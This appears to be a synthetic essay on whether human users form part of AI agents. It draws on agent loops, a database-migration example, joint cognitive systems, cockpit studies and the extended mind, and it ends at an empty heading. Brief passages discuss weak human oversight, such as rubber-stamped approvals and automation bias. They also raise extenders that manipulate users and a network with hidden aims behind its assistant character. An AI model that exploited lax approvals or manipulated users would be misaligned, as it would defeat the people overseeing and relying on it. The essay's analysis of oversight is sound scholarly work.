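# Human users as parts of hybrid human-AI agents

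## The user, the agent loop and the question of where the agent ends

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step and ordinary software executing it. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, AI models were broadly available only as chatbots a couple of years ago, but can now write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. The process usually involves a person, whom this literature calls the user. The user sets the task, and may also answer questions during the work, permit or refuse particular actions, and decide whether the result is acceptable.

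A hybrid human-AI agent is an agent that includes its human user. Opinions differ on whether a user is ever part of the agent. The AI system might be the agent, with the person outside it; the person might be the agent, with the AI as an instrument; or the two might together form one agent. General definitions do not settle the question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. A program, a person, and a person working with a program all fit this definition, so it leaves open where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

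### Language models and characters

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The network is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

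*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. To continue the story well, a network needs not only grammar but also some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. David is a character, a figure in the text with apparent beliefs and goals, and AI assistants are created in much the same way. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Further training makes helpful and accurate lines more likely, and according to Marks and colleagues, this fills in what sort of character the assistant is. They think it is sensible to speak of the assistant's goals, as one would of David's, but much more doubtful to speak of the network's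 goals.

The character may not account for all the goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the network as an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, to the network as something with alien aims that uses the character as a mask. In a halfway case, training for user engagement produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention, although no character has that aim. They leave the question open, so it is unclear where the agent is located even before considering the user.

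### The scaffold and the loop

On its own a model only produces text, and it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and feeds results back to it. (Companies often call it a harness.) The agent loop is the repeated cycle in which a model in a scaffold chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result returns to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

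1. The user types a request. The scaffold places it at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about permissions and the name of the folder the user is working in.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which generates a continuation.
3. The continuation is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format for the scaffold to do something, such as list the files in a folder.
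4. After a tool call, the scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and returns to step 2.
5. After a message, the turn ends and control goes back to the user. The message may report finished work or ask a question.

A single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the scaffold sends the earlier conversation along with the new message, so the prompt keeps growing. Models can take in only so much text at once, and near the limit the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works*, its guide to a rival coding agent, that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can disappear at this point. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a formal model of scaffolds to make the general point that an instruction does not constrain the next action merely by being in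 storage. A user may therefore believe that a rule is in force when the loop no longer contains it.

### Where a person enters

"You're part of this loop too," Anthropic tells users of Claude Code. The user first sets the goal, often together with standing rules in a file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. During the work, the model may ask the user questions. Claude Code gives it a tool for this, on the same list as the tool for starting a subordinate agent. The user may also have to approve individual actions before they run. The user can interrupt at any time, either by pressing a key that cancels the running action or by typing a correction, which reaches the model once the current tool calls finish. Finally, the user accepts the result, or rejects it and writes another request. In the turn-based loops of Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a turn can end as soon as the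 model judges the task complete, so any independent check at that stage is left to the user.

Only the first of these contributions is necessary. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it edits files or runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 2026.

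Most of what the user contributes reaches the model as text in the prompt. The scaffold labels the user's messages, and the label affects how much weight the model gives them, but a correction from the user and an error message from a failed test both arrive as tokens. This could be a reason to treat the user as an outside source of input or as one more component of the agent. Approval works differently because it acts on the scaffold, which does not run the proposed command unless the user approves it.

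### A database and three developers

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a company's customer database to a new format. The old format keeps each address in a single field, and the new one has separate fields for street, town and postcode. The agent has to read the old structure, write a conversion script, try it on a copy, run it on the real records and delete the old field. Deletion is the dangerous step, because if the script has garbled the foreign addresses, only a separate backup can restore them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but Anthropic notes that these copies don't cover remote systems such as databases.

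Three versions of the developer could use the same model, scaffold and database. The hands-on developer plans the conversion, reads the script, notices the problem with foreign addresses and corrects the agent at every step. The rubber-stamping developer gets an approval prompt before each command and approves them all without reading them. The overnight developer types in the goal, goes home and looks at the result the next morning.

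The hands-on developer does more than most users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users typically decide what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to Claude. Overnight runs are also ordinary. Anthropic says that research agents at Nuro, one of its customers, work through the night and return code for review by morning. For high-stakes changes to live systems, though, Anthropic still advises people to review the actions themselves, and the overnight developer has ignored that advice.

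Feng and colleagues sort such cases by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The hands-on developer is roughly a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over the work. The overnight developer is close to an observer, who can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch but has no other influence. The rubber-stamping developer is officially an approver. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, which fits the rubber-stamping case poorly. This developer and the hands-on one could be using identical settings and differ in what they do with the prompts, so a boundary based on the design alone would treat them the same way.

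### Five places to draw the line

The smallest candidate for "the agent" is the character. If the character is the agent, the assistant in the dialogue migrates the database, and the network and scaffold are what it runs on. Even the character may not exist wholly inside the machine. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters arise in the exchange between user and model, as each anticipates what the other will do, so the user helps to sustain the character. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards a persisting character as an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive steps of one conversation.

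One could instead identify the agent with the model's weights. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) surveys the candidates for the owner of a language model's mind-like states and relays three objections from David Chalmers to choosing the model: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. While the overnight developer sleeps, the same weights may be producing poems and tax advice for other people. Beckmann and Butlin see more promise in the model as it runs in one particular conversation, whatever hardware it runs on, and in two variants that also involve the character.

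Engineers usually use "agent" to mean the scaffolded system, which combines the model and its software. Feng and colleagues define AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more models, and Bolin at times uses "agent" for the harness alone. The boundary of the scaffolded system is also unclear. Trott asks in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* whether the web pages behind a search engine belong to a system that can search them. Few people would call the customer database part of the coding agent, but the file of notes it keeps between sessions is a harder case.

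A wider boundary around the agent includes both the scaffolded system and its user. The hands-on developer's knowledge of foreign addresses is then part of the agent, and so are the rubber-stamping developer's inattention and, arguably, the overnight developer's absence.

At its widest, the agent could include the organisation around the user and the agent loop. Administrators can set the permission mode for a whole company, so someone who has never seen the customer database may have decided whether the developer gets approval prompts.

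These candidates need not all compete. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Jones and colleagues, who argue that one can count language models at different levels in different contexts, and the same may hold for agents. It is therefore important to say which candidate a given claim is about.

### What depends on the choice

Predictions can go wrong when they use one system's track record to forecast how another will behave. Trott gives the example of a model connected to a calculator, which will probably give more accurate answers than the model alone. Anyone who wants a mathematics tutor therefore needs to know which of the two produced the good results. A user can make a similar difference. A long run of clean migrations under the hands-on developer is weak evidence about what will happen overnight without the developer, who may have caught the errors.

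Responsibility also depends on where the agent ends. As Beckmann and Butlin observe, we hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. Suppose the foreign addresses are lost in a deletion. If the developer is part of the agent, the deletion is partly the developer's own act. If the developer is instead a principal, the person on whose behalf a separate agent acts, then that agent made the deletion for the developer, and any blame the developer bears is for how they delegated and supervised the work.

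A company may tell its customers that a human approved every command. This is true even if the developer rubber-stamped them all. How much it should reassure customers depends partly on whether the approval was an outside check or just another step in the process that needed checking. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that can do so only after a simple approval from its user, and judge the risks of the two to be similar.

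Human oversight means that a person who is able to monitor, correct or stop an automated system does so. A developer who can watch the migration but cannot stop or correct it, and could not recognise a harmful command, is not providing oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of one's own checks, either by following it or by missing what it fails to flag. A developer can show this bias by approving a destructive command because the agent proposed it, or by overlooking the lost addresses because the agent left them out of its closing message.

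There are four main positions on where the user belongs. People who study joint cognitive systems analyse person and machine as one system that pursues a goal and keeps control of a process, so for them the developer and the coding agent migrate the database together. Others hold that the developer is the agent throughout, and that the AI system extends the developer's mind and ability to act. On a more familiar view, the AI system is the agent, and the developer is outside it as the principal who gives instructions and may supervise. On the fourth view, the AI system runs the task, and the developer is a part that it uses when it needs a password, a preference or approval.

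## The view that person and machine form one system

Cognitive systems engineering is the study of how people and machines together keep control of demanding work, such as running a nuclear plant or landing an airliner. The field took shape in the 1970s and early 1980s, as computers spread through industry. It was partly a response to failures such as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and to psychological models that, as Baxter writes in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), treated people as relatively simple information processors. Two of its founders, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, proposed in a 1983 paper that engineers should treat the operator and the machine as one joint cognitive system. In the database example, engineers would mainly ask whether the developer and the coding agent together keep the customer records under control.

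### The case for studying the pair

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, calls a system cognitive if it pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. People and some computer programs fit this definition. Following the 1983 paper, Woods also applies it to a single system made up of both.

Woods argues for this wider unit by imagining a computer consultant, much like the diagnostic programs of the time. The user starts a session, the program requests data, the user collects it, and the program offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Designers judged such a program by how often its solutions were correct. But the design also requires the person to fetch data for the machine and filter out its bad answers, and nobody has planned either job properly. The person remains responsible for the outcome but in practice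 can only accept or reject the solution, much like the rubber-stamping developer forty years later. Woods expects some users to reject everything, and others to accept everything because the consequences of wrongly overriding the computer would be too serious for them.

Woods divides filtering into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before accepting a solution. The rubber-stamping developer may have excellent sensitivity, and would perhaps spot the garbled foreign addresses at a glance, but this makes no difference because their criterion is so lax that they accept everything.

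Woods also reports an analysis, done with Robert Sorkin, of systems in which an automated alarm goes off and a person decides whether to believe it. The combination could do significantly better or worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm went off and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy. Even a sensitive alarm quickly lost its value as evidence if it was biased towards going off. This is probably the best argument for treating person and machine as one system, because some aspects of performance depend on how the alarm and the operator interact, and an engineer who tested them separately would miss these.

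By 2005, when Hollnagel and Woods published the first of two books called *Joint Cognitive Systems*, the definition of a cognitive system had changed. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of both books, quotes the new definition, in which a cognitive system learns from experience and adjusts what it does in pursuit of "specific anti-entropic ends". Anti-entropic means working against disorder, as when a pilot holds a steady course or a developer keeps addresses intact. The new definition replaces knowledge with control, which doesn't require producing anything, since a tightrope walker is in control for as long as they don't fall.

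A person and an artefact easily qualify as a joint cognitive system, because what goes on inside the pair doesn't matter. In Baxter's account, a person alone is a cognitive system, and using any artefact makes it a joint one, so a person with a pair of scissors would count. In practice, the field concentrates on cases where using the artefact takes some planning, where the artefact is partly unpredictable, or where events move at a pace the user does not set. A coding agent meets all three conditions.

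### Co-agency and the trouble with lists

Hollnagel and Woods call what person and machine do together "co-agency", a term they prefer to "interaction". Interaction suggests two separate systems with an interface between them, so the engineer's job is to improve the messages that cross it. With co-agency, the engineer starts from what the two achieve together. An engineer thinking about interaction might reword the approval prompt to make the proposed command easier to understand, while one thinking about co-agency would ask how the pair will notice a garbled address, and might have the prompt show twenty converted foreign addresses beside the originals.

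Not every pairing is a good one. Bade describes the 2005 book's distinction between a machine that amplifies the operator's abilities and one that interprets the world for the operator. With an amplifier, the operator deals with the process through the machine and controls it better. With an interpreter, the operator mostly experiences the machine's presentation of the process, and may end up with shallow knowledge that depends on that presentation. Hollnagel and Woods thought more sophisticated computers would more often serve as interpreters. A developer who reads the conversion script is using the agent as something like an amplifier, while one who reads only the agent's closing message is using it as an interpreter.

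Co-agency was also a reply to an older way of dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing the two and assigning each function to whichever performs it better. Engineers later called such a comparison a MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A modern list for the database migration might put writing code quickly and never getting bored under the agent, and knowing the customers under the developer. The agent would therefore write the script and the developer would approve it.

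Such a list wrongly assumes that the work consists of independent tasks, and that a task stays the same when somebody else takes over the one next to it. The developer would have learned where the script is likely to fail by writing it, so handing over the writing makes the script harder to approve. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, recall similar observations by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to monitor a system installed because it was supposed to be more reliable than the operator.

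Woods and Hollnagel's 2006 book extends the criticism to scales that rank automation by how much of the person's work the machine takes over. Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator to observer, form a scale of this kind. The roles still help describe a product, but they don't show whether a particular approver can approve well.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further and trace many of the failings of human factors engineering to the view of humans as parts or components of work systems. This is surprising from Hollnagel, who had argued for the joint system for decades, but they are objecting to the idea of a person as a mechanical component whose variability is a defect. They think systems work largely because people vary what they do to fill the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams with new monitoring equipment. Before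 each heart operation, technicians had to plug in cables, label and zero the channels, and arrange them on the display so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams did this so routinely that they came to call the result the "normal" screen. A person can thus be part of a joint system because of work that appears in no specification. An approval prompt that offers only "yes" and "no" leaves little room for such work. Bade quotes a warning from the 2005 book that a small menu of choices forces people to behave like automata.

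### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The most detailed demonstration of what a joint system can do comes from the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who observed more than a hundred flights from airline cockpits. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) gives a simplified account of one routine task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and below that speed the aircraft comes dangerously close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. Extending the panels too early puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore has to match each setting to the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight that day.

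About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument panel. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds. A booklet in the cockpit has one speed card for roughly every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot opens it at the card for 122,000 pounds. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 knots with full flaps. Choosing the card for the right weight gives the right speeds without any calculation. The pilot then props the card where both pilots can see it.

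The pilots next set the speed bugs, four small pointers that slide by hand around the rim of each pilot's airspeed dial. The pilot who is not flying sets the bugs on one dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots and reads the values aloud. The other pilot repeats the values and sets the bugs on the second dial. The same speeds now exist on the card, on two dials, briefly as spoken words, and to some unknown degree in the two pilots' memories.

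As the aircraft slows, the needle moves round the dial towards the first marker. The pilot flying sees it approaching and calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. Neither has to recall the number 227. They still have to remember which setting goes with which marker, but they can see whether the needle is near the marker instead of comparing two numbers.

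On the final approach, both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card, and confirm aloud that they agree. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent, and after that speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots off. These callouts let the pilot flying hear the speed while looking elsewhere. A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so the speed is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points at any part of it. The engineers chose that width for a different reason, and pilots discovered this use themselves.

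Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid for the pilots, because they do not improve the pilots' own memories. The crew creates a record, keeps it for ten or fifteen minutes and uses it to guide later action, which is what a memory does, but most of the record is on cards and dials. The cards and dials are not a memory by themselves either, since it takes a trained pilot to see a marker as a flap setting. A complete theory of individual human memory would therefore leave most of this process unexplained. Hutchins analyses the cockpit as a whole, not either pilot. Whether tools can literally be part of a person's mind is a separate question, about the extended mind.

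The hands-on developer and the coding agent have a file of standing rules that works somewhat like the speed card. The developer also typed a warning about foreign addresses early in the conversation, but this is less secure than a marker on a dial because the scaffold may later drop it. The marker stays put when a pilot is interrupted, and both pilots can see it.

### Where the joint system ends

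Hutchins could take the cockpit as the unit because most of the relevant objects were inside it. The boundary is less obvious in other cases. *Work with technology* (1995), a chapter in a volume that Hollnagel co-edited, calls the choice of how much to include "entirely pragmatic". Sometimes the joint system ends at the walls of the control room, but often the analyst also has to include management, training, safety policies and software design.

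The 2005 book gives a more definite rule. A candidate belongs inside the joint system if its functioning matters to the system's ability to keep control and the system can effectively control it. Something that matters but that the system cannot control, such as the weather around an aircraft, belongs to the environment. Something that makes no difference to control can usually be ignored.

To apply the rule, the analyst has to know what the system is meant to control and have some system in mind as a starting point. If the purpose is to move every address intact and the starting point is the model with its scaffold, then the hands-on developer is part of the system. The developer's knowledge of foreign addresses matters to that purpose. The agent cannot give the developer orders, but it can show the developer a sample of the output and rely on getting a considered answer. Effective control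 here means keeping variation within acceptable limits, and the developer and the agent each do this for the other.

The developer who approves every command without checking it is harder to place. The work cannot continue without the approvals, but approvals that never vary do nothing to protect the addresses, and a script that always clicked "yes" would do as well. The company imagines that the developer checks each command, which would put the developer inside the system. In practice the developer doesn't check, and the agent has no way of making them do so even though the check matters a great deal, so the developer is part of the environment.

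Whether the overnight developer is part of the system depends on the period being analyzed. Between midnight and morning, the developer is outside it, neither affecting the migration nor responding to it. But the whole job also includes setting the goal, inspecting the result and perhaps restoring a backup, and over that period the developer is part of the system. Lundberg's Joint Control Framework covers episodes like this, in which control passes back and forth between people and machines with varying degrees of autonomy. In its terms, the developer hands over control in the evening and takes it back the next day.

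The rule has the advantage that it can separate the hands-on developer from the rubber-stamping one even when their settings are identical. But read literally, it may also include the customer database, which matters to the task and which the agent can read and change. Researchers disagree about such cases. *Design of joint systems* (Norros and Salo, 2009) compares Hollnagel and Woods's approach, which centres on the person and the technology, with two others that count the environment as part of the joint system, because the activity is always directed at something in it. Few people would say that the customers' addresses helped to carry out the migration, so the boundary of a joint system is evidently not always the boundary of an agent.

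### User and language model as one system

Several recent authors have applied the approach to modern AI. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) draws on Hutchins, among others, and takes the human and the language model together as its unit of analysis. The pair can drift, settle on an answer too early or reinforce shared biases. For example, a user who suspects that all the addresses follow the British pattern may ask a leading question, get a fluent confirmation and stop looking. If the suspicion is wrong, both the user and the model have contributed to the error. The model can do this without having intentions, because it only has to affect how the person reasons.

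*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents the AI system as a second cognitive agent inside the joint system. Its examples include a driver sharing control with an onboard AI, and a large airliner with one human pilot and an AI co-pilot, whose division of tasks changes during the flight. This view is more conventional than co-agency because it starts with two agents who then collaborate. It may also suit language models better than the original theory did, because a coding agent, unlike a landing-speed marker, can propose an alternative, such as a different migration plan.

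Another proposal treats the user and the model as a single control system in which each continually adjusts to the other. It uses the mathematics of partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker acts without seeing the true state directly. After each action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the decision-maker receives incomplete information about the new state. It uses this information to update its estimate of the state, then chooses the next action to maximise expected reward. The hidden state might include what the developer wants and whether the model has understood it. The proposal is attractive because, unlike ordinary training methods, it doesn't require either side to treat the user's preferences as fixed in advance. So far, though, it is a conceptual design with a plan for testing. The standard mathematics also has one decision-maker and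 one reward, so applying it to the pair requires assuming that they share a goal.

### A unit of analysis or an agent

Philosophers have challenged this assumption more strongly than any other part of the approach. An ecologist can study a lake as one system without supposing that the lake wants anything, and perhaps an engineer can study a cockpit in the same way. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg separates the claim that a group with its tools processes information from the stronger claim that it has some form of agency. Hutchins seems to make both claims in *Cognition in the Wild*, a longer study of navigation aboard a navy ship. Some crew members take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another plots the ship's position on a chart. Hutchins attributes remembering, error detection and even confirmation bias to the team and its instruments as a whole, and means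 this literally.

A critic can accept almost everything in the description and still deny that person and machine form one system. The whole team is needed to work out the ship's position, but the person at the chart may be the one who knows it. The philosopher Robert Rupert, whose work Blomberg discusses, argues that understanding people's thinking may require studying their surroundings, even if the surroundings do none of the thinking. The critic can say the same of the cockpit, where two pilots with their own goals use a card and some markers.

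Most engineers in this tradition could accept the point without changing how they work. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods say that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that it is useful in practice to describe them that way. The word "agent" often means little more than this in their field. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019) counts the systems and artefacts in a DC-9 cockpit as agents because they transform information, which doesn't imply that they want anything. Blomberg agrees that treating person and machine as one unit is unproblematic when the aim is to understand a workplace and the role that technology could play in it.

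The engineers could also make a stronger reply. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, the cross-check will often expose the mistake, whichever pilot made it. We can predict this correction by saying that the cockpit aims to keep speed and wing setting matched, without knowing which pilot was careless. The hands-on developer and the coding agent may behave similarly, with the developer catching the garbled addresses and the agent's tests catching the developer's typing errors. Saying that the pair aims at an intact database would then be informative. If we said the same of the rubber-stamping developer and the agent, we would expect corrections that do not happen.

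Even in the good case, however, the goal is the developer's. Hollnagel and Woods say, in a passage Bade cites, that the purpose of a joint system is in practice often identical to that of its human part, although larger entities such as organisations may have purposes of their own. One could therefore describe the hands-on migration as the developer pursuing a goal with a capable instrument, and predict the same corrections. The engineering case is strong on how to explain and improve the pair's control over the records, but much weaker on whether the pair has any goal the developer lacks. A boundary that moves with the purpose of the analysis also cannot settle who is to blame for a lost address, since the developer and the company might each choose the boundary that suits them.

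## The view that the user is the agent and the AI extends it

If the goal of the migration is the developer's, perhaps the developer is the only agent, and the model and scaffold are things the developer thinks and acts with. Philosophers defended a version of this idea long before coding agents existed. Blame would be easier to assign than in a joint system, because there would be only one agent, whose goals and duties are already familiar. The open question would be how far that agent extends beyond the body.

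### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the rotation or press a button that rotates the shape on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a 90-degree turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. A pragmatic action, such as cementing a hole in a dam, changes the world because somebody wants the change itself.

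Suppose a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers expect us to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that one is inside the skull. This leads to what philosophers call the parity principle. If we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in their head, we should count it when it happens outside. The person and the object form a coupled system, and taking away the object reduces what the person can do, much as removing part of the brain would. (Critics reply that being causally coupled to something doesn't make it a part of you.)

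The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one, that a person's beliefs can lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers argue for the second claim by comparing two museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down new information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

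Clark and Chalmers think it is needlessly complicated to say instead that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook. He uses the notebook so constantly that mentioning it whenever we explain his actions would be like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, exactly like Otto except that he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The difference between the two men's beliefs would then lie in their notebooks.

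Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's mind. He always has it with him, he can get at its contents easily, he accepts them without checking, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Clark and Chalmers don't offer these as a strict definition, and they have doubts about the fourth, since people pick up many ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them. But if the fourth is dropped, someone who carries a telephone directory everywhere and trusts it completely would believe thousands of numbers they have never read.

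The parity argument fits some parts of the database migration better than others. If the developer worked out the conversion script mentally, we would call that thinking, so parity gives some reason to count it as the developer's thinking when the model writes the script. The argument fits the deletion of the old field less well, because deleting it is a pragmatic action, like pouring the cement. Even if a tool is part of the developer's mind, it doesn't follow that everything the tool does is the developer's act.

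It is also unclear who "Otto" is. If he is the man, his mind now includes a notebook. But the believer could also be a larger system of man and notebook, in which case the man himself may not have the belief. This second reading is close to the engineers' joint system. Clark has tended to keep the person at the centre. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and then disputes, he writes that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound".

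### From a notebook to a language model

Clark applies the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He thinks it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, a developer working with a coding agent is doing something much like long multiplication on paper. The view is plausible about people in general, but it doesn't tell us which AI systems count as part of the user's thinking.

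The third condition is especially hard for language models to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas people should check what a model tells them. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, in the migration, the condition therefore keeps the coding agent outside the mind of the hands-on developer, who reads the script sceptically, but brings it closer to being part of the mind of the rubber-stamping developer, who accepts everything.

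One response is to weaken the condition. People do check their memories when they have reason to doubt them, and Inga might look up the address if she felt unsure of it. Perhaps a person's trust only needs to rise and fall with the reliability of the source, in which case the hands-on developer comes closer to meeting the condition. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of an "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. Extenders adapt to their users and have considerable abilities of their own, which creates risks of lost skill, dependence and manipulation. The risk of manipulation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user is the only agent. If a company can manipulate a developer through an extender, the extender also serves the company's goals.

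Counting the AI as part of the user also changes how to interpret the rules companies place on it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when people rely on a system deeply enough, these rules are better understood as interventions in their cognition. It appeals to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference. The argument is more convincing when a company makes the model refuse to discuss an idea than when it blocks a deletion command, because freedom of thought doesn't include a right to delete a database, even if the AI that helped plan the deletion counts as part of the user's mind.

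### Three conditions for autonomous agency

If the AI system could not be an agent, the user would be the agent by default. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They accept that it could comfortably count as one if having a mind were only a matter of processing information. But they start from the enactive approach, which ties minds to the activity of living bodies. On this approach, an agent acts by itself, according to its own goals or norms, and must meet three conditions.

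Individuality means that the agent produces or at least sustains itself, and thereby distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, makes its components and the membrane around them. Normativity means that things can go well or badly for the agent by standards that arise from its producing or sustaining itself. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to keep going. Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does, as the bacterium is when it swims towards more sugar. A hospital patient whose nurse does everything for them is not the one acting, even if they get exactly what they want.

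People meet the conditions at more than one level. A person's habits and commitments sustain one another and make up an identity, which sets standards of its own. A developer may care about the customers' addresses partly because they see themselves as someone who does careful work.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the first two conditions. People build and maintain it, its own activity leaves its network unchanged, and engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces. It fails the third only in part. The bare model only responds to a prompt, but a scaffold gives it memory, plans, tools and a way to review its own output, so more of what happens originates with the system. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. This comparison puts the model, rather than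 the user, in the position of Otto with his notebook. The developer's file of standing rules is also a notebook for the model, which depends on it even though the developer may not have opened it for months.

Barandiaran and Almendros wrote when AI agents did far worse than people at long tasks. Anthropic now notes that the best models can complete software tasks that would take a person hours, working through obstacles on the way. This makes the three conditions harder to defend, though it doesn't refute them, because they concern how a system is organised and not how well it performs. While the overnight developer sleeps, something is reading error messages, revising the script and trying again, yet the developer is the only candidate that meets all three conditions.

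Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that only agents perform actions, while machines carry out operations, which are sequences of events that we interpret as serving some end. On this account, much of the overnight migration is an operation and not anyone's action. That may be right, but it isn't enough to support the view that the AI extends the user as agent. Even if the developer is the only agent involved, it doesn't follow that everything that happened was the developer's doing.

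### Midtention

Even if the model is not an agent, it may play a larger part in the user's agency than a notebook can. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe someone at a conference who wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker finishes the sentence with it. The word expresses the speaker's own opinion and is the one they were looking for, but it came from someone else.

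A language model can take the colleague's place. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence, and it suggested "dense and abstract for some readers". They expect that a model adjusted to one person's emails and papers could supply "abstruse". They call this "midtention", a term from Barandiaran and Almendros that blends "intention" and "extension". The model's output becomes part of the user's intention while that intention is still forming, and the user takes the output as their own.

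They think the conditions for Otto's notebook cannot capture this, because those conditions rest on the assumption that only the person generates anything. The less we notice a passive tool, the more directly it seems to carry out what we intend. But a smart tennis racket could anticipate and correct each stroke while the player feels completely in control. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also imagine clay that starts to shape itself under the potter's hands, guided by the history of pottery and the potter's own earlier work. In such cases, a smooth experience is poor evidence that the result came from the user.

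Midtention happens in exchanges smaller than the complete statements of a conversation and larger than events in the brain. Code completion, in which the model suggests the rest of a line as the developer types, fits well. An agent loop that runs thirty commands fits badly, because the developer's intention is not forming during those commands. Something like midtention is more likely to occur during planning. The developer begins to describe what should happen to the foreign addresses, the model suggests sorting them by country first, and the developer says that this is exactly what they meant. The developer may be right, but neither they nor anyone reading the transcript can easily tell whether the model identified an intention the developer already had or supplied a new one.

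### Cyborgism and the question of who steers

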